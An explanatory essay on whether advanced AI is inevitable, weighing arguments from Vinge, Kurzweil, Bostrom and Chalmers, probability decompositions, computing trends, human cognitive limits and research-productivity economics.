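# Whether advanced AI is inevitable: arguments from human limits, computing trends and economic incentives

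## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all of them. Some people building such systems describe their arrival as a matter of time. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has called the future that exponential technology will bring "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has argued that technology develops according to its own logic and that an AI-driven transformation will follow. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces both views to a line of argument that began in the early 1980s.

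The term AGI is newer than the argument that advanced AI is inevitable. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that could replace a human mind in essentially any kind of operation. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure AGI by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tests to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in it. Two people can therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive only because they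 are using different standards.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of these:

- AGI is possible. No law of physics or mathematics rules it out.
- AGI will come eventually, at a date nobody needs to name.
- AGI will come by a stated date, such as 2035.
- Nobody could prevent AGI, even if most governments wanted to.

People often confuse the claims that AGI is possible, that it will arrive by a given date and that nobody could prevent it, but different evidence bears on each. Neuroscience and the theory of computation bear on whether AGI is possible. Trends in chips and methods bear on whether it will arrive by a given date, and published forecasts of that probability range from under 1 per cent to near-certainty. Evidence on whether anyone could prevent it comes from the behaviour of states and firms and from past attempts to hold technologies back.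 AGI could arrive by 2035 even if it was preventable, for example if nobody signed a treaty that would have stopped it.

Only the claim that nobody could prevent AGI fits the strict sense of "inevitable". That claim usually rests on technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives, more than human choices, determine which technologies appear and in what order. The start-up Mechanize defends a version of this view about the full automation of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a stronger form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. It objects that institutions and interests help to steer technology.

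A simple product keeps the pieces apart:

P(AGI by date T) = P(feasible) × P(resources and methods suffice by T, given feasible) × P(not stopped, given both)

Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that AGI is feasible, 80 per cent sure that money, chips and methods will suffice by the chosen date if it is, and 90 per cent sure that no ban, war or collapse will get in the way. Multiplying these gives 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Despite this person's confidence at each step, there is nearly one chance in three that AGI will not arrive on time. To be 95 per cent sure that it will, they would need to average more than 98 per cent across the three steps.

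The conditions ("given feasible", "given both") are needed because the steps are not independent. If AGI turns out to need only modest hardware, it will come sooner and be harder for governments to stop. Enormous data centres would be easier to regulate, and if AGI also took decades of work, governments would have plenty of time to do it.

### Why "eventually" is easier to defend than a date

The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour, but who will predictably be at her destination after five.

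A small yearly chance can also add up to near certainty over a long period. If AGI has a constant 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, independent of what happened in earlier years, the chance that it has still not arrived after n years is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that it has arrived is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The chance of arrival is 18 per cent after 10 years, 64 per cent after 50, 87 per cent after 100 and about 98 per cent after 200. A person who accepts these numbers should consider AGI unlikely in the next decade but very likely within two centuries.

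The calculation holds only if the yearly chance is constant and the years are independent. A lasting ban would push the yearly chance close to zero for as long as it held. A collapse of industrial civilisation would do the same, permanently if nobody rebuilt. If AGI is impossible, the yearly chance was always zero. Someone might give equal weight to two views, one that the yearly chance is 4 per cent and the other that AGI is impossible. The average for the first year is again 2 per cent, but the chance over 200 years is only about 50 per cent, because the years are no longer independent when they all depend on whether AGI is possible.

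A chance that fades over time has a similar effect. If it starts at 2 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total chance never passes about 33 per cent. Discussing whether a civilisation could rise and fall for ever within a narrow band, Bostrom notes that any repeated chance of breaking out adds up to certainty unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough.

### From Vinge to Bostrom

The modern claim of inevitability starts with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes the piece in its entry on "singularity": "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." After that, Vinge thought, the world would pass beyond human understanding. Even then, Vinge allowed for an exception,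 writing that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between.

Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge added dates and a mechanism to the claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence, or superintelligence, by routes that included AI and enhanced human brains. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but the argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on it.

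Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone. Vinge also applied it to a world in which every government understood and feared the danger, but it is much weaker there, because "someone else" would have to be a group able to do the work in hiding or a government willing to cheat.

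The "if" in that sentence is also an important condition. Vinge took seriously the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge predicted that, in that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

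The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to replace Vinge's expectation with a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so progress grows exponentially. Any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. When one method runs out, another takes over. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

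Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers (W), so V = c₁W. He also assumes that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which means that both W and V grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

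The result depends almost entirely on the first assumption, that power is proportional to knowledge. Had Kurzweil assumed that power rises with the square root of knowledge, the same steps would have given linear growth in power. We can't tell from the equations whether the assumption is right. Kurzweil considers it conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply one another's effects. Bostrom raises the opposite worry about arguments of this kind, that people make the easiest improvements first, so each later one may take more effort.

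Kurzweil argues that commercial incentives will keep advanced AI from being prevented. He says human-level machines will come from millions of small advances, each of which pays for itself. His speech-recognition company could sell its previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price of the latest one, and could not give away the version before that. Giving up technological progress, he argues, would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations.

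Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the claim as a conditional, the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability once it exists. Bostrom also lists the ways it could fail. Some capability might be consistent with physics yet too hard to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed. Scientific and technological effort might also effectively cease.

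Bostrom does not see difficulty alone as much of an obstacle to AGI, because a long series of feasible steps would only delay it. A permanent barrier would have to be something else, such as AGI requiring a system so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Bostrom also thinks a decision to stop would be hard to sustain, since enough people would have to want it and it would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. That is a fair standard for refuting the claim that AGI will come eventually, but it is far too demanding for a forecast with a date. A ban that collapsed after forty years would be consistent with Bostrom's conjecture but would refute nearly every forecast now in print.

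### Is the dispute about technology or about history?

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, sort the people in this debate into two camps, each with a strong and a weak wing. "Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the outcome as certain, and weak ones, such as Bostrom, treat it as likely. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the curve. Modis fits S-curves where Kurzweil fits exponentials. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, reject or set aside long-range prediction itself.

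According to Fisher and Severini, the camps divide on three questions:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it?
- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, hold steady or stagnate?

They frame the third question as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that slow them. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, the result is the world Kurzweil predicts, and if bottlenecks win, growth fades. They argue that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof, so the dispute is mainly about the philosophy and history of technological change and only secondarily about the machines.

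Fisher and Severini have a good case about long curves. An S-curve and an exponential look alike until the S-curve bends, and Modis's side has been no better than Kurzweil's at predicting when that will happen. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and rising. However, they overstate what a believer in AGI has to prove when they require technology to keep progressing exponentially. Human ability is a roughly fixed level, so steady progress will also reach it, only later.

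Fisher and Severini's most useful point is about the claim that nobody could prevent AGI. People who think a rival is bound to build it have a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Language can reinforce that belief. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to "melt sand", which makes the path from raw earth to thinking machine look like a natural process and obscures the choices along the way. Even if this criticism of the rhetoric is right, AGI might still be very hard to stop.

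### What AI can do in December 2026

Arguments about when advanced AI will arrive rely on a few measures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that achieve the same performance with less compute. A time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job.

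By late 2026 the strongest systems had exceeded the range that some of these measures could reliably cover. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Data on long tasks were already sparse, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In mathematics, AI now solves problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it as the latest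 of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has helped to solve since September. It is less clear how far this ability extends, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

These results bear on the feasibility term in the product more than on the others, but they do not settle it, because a computer can check a proof and much other work has no such test. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that where AI lacks good information on the desired outcome, it will learn mostly from what people do and so will not outperform them. In mathematics, forecasters predicted dates that were much too late. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes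 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

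## Human limits of time, brainpower and communication

People have limited lifespans, fixed brain capacity, and no way to copy what they know directly into another person's brain. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains much of human intelligence by these limits of time, computation and communication. Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, adds that machines need not share them. Engineers can give a machine more data or chips, and they can copy what one machine has learned to another.

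Griffiths's comparison is relevant to whether AGI is inevitable, though he does not forecast AGI. It suggests that machines could outperform people. It may also mean that societies will want such machines, because human limits slow so much work. But people may be too slow and short-lived to work out how to build AGI. Someone could accept any one of these inferences and reject the others.

### How the limits shape human thinking

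A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from. Someone who lives to 80 and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 470,000 hours. Danger often leaves far less time to learn. As Griffiths notes, people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived to see them. People therefore have to learn from a few examples, which requires strong inductive biases. An inductive bias is any influence on a learner's conclusion other than the data, such as a toddler's assumption that a new word names a whole object rather than part of it.

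AI developers can usually add more data, while people can learn only from what they encounter in a lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 400 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. He counts each token as a whole word, but an English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the figure is closer to 3,800 years. That is still more than 30 times what anyone could hear in a million hours, or about 114 years.

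People break problems into parts because their brainpower is fixed. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have too little structure for a person to learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. Their solutions take longer to carry out, but the method fits in a booklet. Griffiths argues that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation, not a requirement of intelligence. Go experts have found some AI systems' moves alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. The systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

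Griffiths uses a theory called rational metareasoning to work out how much thought a decision deserves. A reasoner should choose the computation c that makes this difference as large as possible:

(expected value of the best action after computing c) − (cost of c)

A traveller who values her time at £15 an hour should stop comparing flights and book if another hour of searching would save her only £5 on average, but a machine that can make the same comparison for a fraction of a penny should continue. Cheap computation therefore changes which methods are worth using, as well as how fast they run.

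Since people cannot hand over their experience directly, they rely on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows over generations because people teach, imitate and write things down. Griffiths compares it to a particle filter, an algorithm that divides a large calculation among many small processors. The calculation is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis h when a new piece of data dₙ arrives:

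p(h | d₁…dₙ) ∝ p(dₙ | h) × p(h | d₁…dₙ₋₁)

The new probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well h predicted the new data. Suppose each person believes only one hypothesis, and young people choose their teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's hypothesis predicted the latest data. The share of the population that believes a hypothesis will then roughly match the probability an ideal reasoner would give it, even though no one has calculated that probability. Real people also follow teachers who are famous or nearby, so actual cultures probably do worse.

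Language may owe some of its form to a similar bottleneck. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that minimise the information that the earlier part of a message carries about the later part. These codes broke messages into pieces that resemble words and phrases. Real languages also scored lower than the baselines on this measure.

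### Ten bits per second

Psychologists have been measuring how fast people handle information for most of a century. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the overall human rate at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is:

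2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor first inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking one in means absorbing 65 bits. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds for this, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second with almost no movement involved. Zheng and Meister list many other activities, including these:

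| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The figure for speech comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). Vietnamese speakers produce fewer syllables per second than Spanish speakers but put more information into each one, so they convey information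 at roughly the same rate.

Zheng and Meister calculate only 13 bits per second for English narration. The gap probably arises mainly because Coupé and colleagues judged how predictable a syllable is from the one before it, while the estimate of 1 bit per character allows for the reader's knowledge of much longer stretches of text. The estimated human rate therefore varies by a factor of about three depending on the method, but this difference is small compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

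*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the result for conscious tasks but notes that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The figure describes deliberate thought and action, which people also use to teach one another.

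Copying a trained model is much faster. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. At 16 bits each, they come to 2.8 trillion bits. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer them in about eight hours, while a speaker producing 39 bits per second would need about 2,300 years. Zheng and Meister also estimate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The same connection could transfer that in about five minutes.

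These comparisons understate how effective human teaching can be, because a listener who already knows a lot can learn a great deal from one short sentence. But copying a model is still much faster than training a person. A hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, while a company with the necessary chips can have another copy of a model running in a few hours.

### Why evolution has not built a much larger brain

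A bigger or faster brain would ease the limit on computation, but it would need much more energy. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. The brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but already uses 20 per cent of the calories a person burns at rest, or about 20 watts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could support such a brain only after they learned to cook, which let them get more calories from their food.

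Skull size is another constraint, since a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. Even if evolution or surgery removed that obstacle, signals in a larger brain would take longer to travel the greater distances between neurons, and wiring would fill a larger share of the brain's volume.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be less reliable. Neurons signal using ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open at random. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single valve opening by accident can set off a false signal. Laughlin thinks the thinnest axons in the human cortex are already close to that size. He doubts that brain function has a hard ceiling, but he expects diminishing returns.

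Computer chips face similar trade-offs, since the smallest transistors also become unreliable. But engineers can redesign a chip from scratch, and they can make a data centre far larger than a human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. Signals in a data centre's wires travel roughly a million times faster than in the fastest nerves. The largest data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, about as much power as 50 million human brains.

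### From room to ability

Comparisons of speed, size and power show that human limits are mostly biological and that machines could go well beyond them, but not that anyone knows how to turn the extra capacity into intelligence. Zheng and Meister skip this step when they write that machines will clearly excel at every human task because their computing power doubles every two years. A video camera handles millions of bits a second without understanding them. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American points out that cows are no smarter than mice.

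Once a method exists, though, the extra capacity matters a great deal. Griffiths notes that AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the best Go players in history, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play.

Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) object in *Less is More* that human limits are themselves a source of intelligence, because scarce energy, data and neural capacity force the brain to find compact, general rules. They argue that this is why infants learn so much from so little. AI developers, who can keep adding data and chips, have less reason to look for such rules.

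Language models train on far more words than people hear, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Someone who hears four hours of speech a day for 20 years takes in about 260 million words, and GPT-3 trained on more than a thousand times as many. But in August 2025 Cohen and colleagues also wrote that AI performance was nearing a plateau as new data ran short, and they cited studies that found no formal reasoning in language models. The mathematics results of 2026 contradict these parts of their case.

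Griffiths agrees that limits explain why people learn quickly, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs the same limits to learn as quickly. Developers can train a machine directly to learn fast, an approach called metalearning. An inner loop learns a task from a few examples, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point so that the inner loop does better across many tasks. Griffiths compares the inner loop to a lifetime of learning and the outer loop to evolution. Engineers can also impose a limit on a machine whenever it helps, while people cannot remove theirs.

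The objection is more serious where extra data does not exist. Griffiths cites cosmology, particle physics and software that has to adapt to a new user. Because AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, a system that needed thousands of examples in these areas would fall short, however well it did elsewhere.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

A rough estimate suggests that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires. This weakens another objection, that the brain may already do almost as much thinking per joule as physics allows, which would leave machines less room than their speed suggests. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the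 connections between neurons, and runs on about 20 watts. If each synapse is active once a second, each event uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 70 million times Landauer's minimum.

Defenders of the brain's efficiency consider the minimum a poor standard for judging whether the brain wastes energy. A device that ran so close to it would get about half its bits wrong. A synapse also does more than erase one bit. It responds to signals in degrees, and doing this precisely takes many thousands of charged particles. The brain also needs energy to send signals along its wiring. After allowing for all this, they conclude that a practical device of the same size could be perhaps ten times as energy-efficient as the brain.

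Even if they are right, developers can use more energy. A machine that needed 100 times as much power as a brain for the same work would draw 2 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously for a year would cost about $1,750 in electricity. The chips would cost more, but the extra energy alone would not make the machine more expensive than a salaried worker.

The estimate also assumes that thinking requires as many synaptic events as the brain uses. A person's brain uses about 2,400 joules to multiply two ten-digit numbers in two minutes, while a chip can do it with less than a millionth of a joule. Defenders of the brain's efficiency set arithmetic aside because evolution never selected for it, and they point to vision, where artificial networks learn some of the same features as the brain. But evolution didn't select for much of the work people want from AGI either,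 such as drafting contracts or designing chips.

The argument is stronger against a rapid rise to superintelligence. If the brain is near the limit of efficiency, chips that match it won't be able to get much more efficient, and going far beyond human ability will take more power, more machines or better methods.

### A growing burden of knowledge

Cumulative culture lets people achieve together what none of them could alone, but the more knowledge a society has, the longer each newcomer needs to catch up. Jones (2008), an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. Jones argues that inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which means they need teammates.

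Jones tested this with 2.9 million American patents from 1963 to 1999, mainly the 2.1 million granted from 1975 on, which name the inventors. He also found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates. The records show three trends:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, an increase of 35 per cent.
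- Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. Jones interprets this as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation per decade.

The evidence on age is the weakest of the three because the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample, and he could study first inventions only among people aged 25 to 35.

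Jones also found that drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices only 1.41, as one would expect if drugs require more knowledge. Yet inventors in nearly every field produced their first patent at about age 29. Jones explains this with a model in which the cost of an education is (b × D)^ε, where D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the share of it that a person learns, and ε is a positive number. If the depth doubles, someone who spends the same amount on education can learn only half as large a share. People would avoid a field that demanded many extra years of study without paying more, so deeper fields end up with narrower specialists and larger teams rather than inventors who start later.

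If each inventor can do less, an economy needs more of them to keep progressing at the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, look for this effect by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity by this measure has fallen by about 7 per cent a year. They find similar declines across a range of industries, products and firms.

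This definition of productivity treats steady percentage growth as normal, but Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there is no reason to expect it. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first one did. It is unsurprising that this takes more people. Even so, anyone who wants the doublings to continue still needs a growing number of researchers.

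### Are people the bottleneck?

If research is short of people, societies have a strong reason to want machines that can do it. Recent work on firms casts doubt on the shortage. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that patents per unit of research spending have been increasing, but that firms' average growth has declined after accounting for growth in patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, also found that returns to research had risen sharply, but that new ideas seem to make rivals' technologies obsolete sooner.

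Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* concludes that the constraint on growth is in markets, where innovative firms struggle to win customers from established ones, rather than in research. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the same reasoning to AI and questions whether a vast supply of artificial researchers would raise growth as much as people expect.

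The two sides partly measure different things. Bloom and colleagues measure technical results such as transistor density, while Fort and colleagues count patents, which firms may file for legal or competitive reasons without having more ideas. Each doubling of chip density can therefore need more engineers even while companies get more patents for their money. The new findings weaken the claim that a shortage of researchers is holding back the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that firms will want machines to do research, since a company can gain from cheaper research even if its new products only take customers from a rival.

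Human limits create demand for help, but not necessarily for AGI. Griffiths observes that people are unusual machines because they combine autonomy, generality and the ability to act in real time, and that engineers can usually build a machine for a task without combining these features. A laboratory short of chemists may need only a program that predicts reactions. AGI becomes the natural choice if one general system turns out to be cheaper than thousands of specialised ones, which is plausible but depends on the cost of AI rather than on human limits.

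### Could the same limits stop people from building AGI?

The burden of knowledge applies to AI researchers too. If each advance needs more researchers with longer training than the last, progress could become very slow before anyone reaches AGI.

These limits are less of an obstacle partly because nobody has to understand all of AGI to build it. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which began as one engineer's idea but needed another, Federico Faggin, to turn it into a working chip. Besides dividing the work, AI developers can train their systems instead of writing down everything the systems should know. Griffiths notes that adding data has often worked better than designing good inductive biases by hand. Developers need to find a learning procedure that works, which is a much smaller task than specifying a mind. AI can also ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the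 work.

A second reason for doubt is that falling research productivity slows progress without necessarily stopping it. Suppose the growth rate of a technology's level A is cL/A^β, where L is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If L stays fixed and β is positive, the growth rate keeps falling, but A still passes any given level eventually. AGI would be out of reach only if A had a ceiling below human ability or the work stopped. The evidence on patents and chips doesn't point to such a ceiling.

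How long AGI would take depends on how quickly improvements get harder, which β measures. Suppose that AGI requires a tenfold improvement, that progress starts at 10 per cent a year and that the number of researchers never changes. If β = 0, meaning that improvements do not get harder, the wait is about 23 years. It is 90 years if β = 1 and 495 years if β = 2. More researchers would shorten the last two waits, as they did for Moore's Law, and so would machines that do research. The limits of human minds are consistent with all of these dates, so forecasters need evidence about chips, methods and spending to choose among them.

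## Whether human-level intelligence can be engineered: evolution and an impossibility proof

Every estimate of how long AGI will take assumes that people can build it. The usual argument for this is that brains are physical objects that evolution produced without a plan, so engineers should be able to produce something equally capable. This argument supports less than many of its defenders think. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they presented as a proof that no practical method can learn human-like thinking from data, but the proof concerns a different problem from the one AI developers face.

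### The brain as an existence proof

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the case for feasibility in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers is a philosopher of mind. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. His first argument relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves:

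1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a war or a ban.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the liver fit that description, and biology gives little reason to treat the brain differently. Someone could reject the first premise by claiming that a nonphysical mind controls the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects what people do.

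Other critics accept that the brain obeys physical laws but deny that a computer could imitate it. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that AI does not have to be a conventional computer program. If the brain uses such a quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too. Neural networks already work without explicit symbolic rules.

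John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a perfect emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. That is reasonable here, because a system that designs drugs and runs companies would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

The second premise is harder to defend. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, but this doesn't account for the computing power required. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) gives about 1,000 operations per simulated second for a very simple model of a neuron and about 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. Models that also represent the neuron's separate compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as the electrically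 realistic model. For a brain with nearly 10¹¹ neurons, the total is therefore about 10¹⁴ operations per second with the simplest model and 10²⁰ or more with the most detailed. Japan's K computer, the paper's point of comparison, managed about 10¹⁶. Whether emulation is practical depends on how much of this detail matters to thought, which nobody knows. Researchers would also have to measure a brain closely enough to copy it.

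Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think no amount of computing power would produce human-level intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough for a computer to emulate them. One reply is that AGI does not require a copy of the brain, only something that performs the same functions. Another is that the brain may itself compute, in a broader sense than a standard computer does, and so may be a machine. Weather forecasting supports the first reply. Forecasters cannot predict the weather a month ahead, because small errors grow, but their models still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an artificial lawyer would have to draft good contracts, but would not need to predict what any particular lawyer would write. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore much stronger against a perfect replica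 of a person than against AGI.

### What Chalmers's argument leaves open

Besides emulation, Chalmers lists direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning as possible routes, and he doubts only that direct programming will succeed. In 2010 he thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at more than one half.

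The argument holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, which he considers more likely, in which people lose interest in building AI or actively prevent it. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that AI will arrive unless something stops it. For example, if the right algorithms were too hard to find, people would never have had the capacity to build AI, and a premise would be false.

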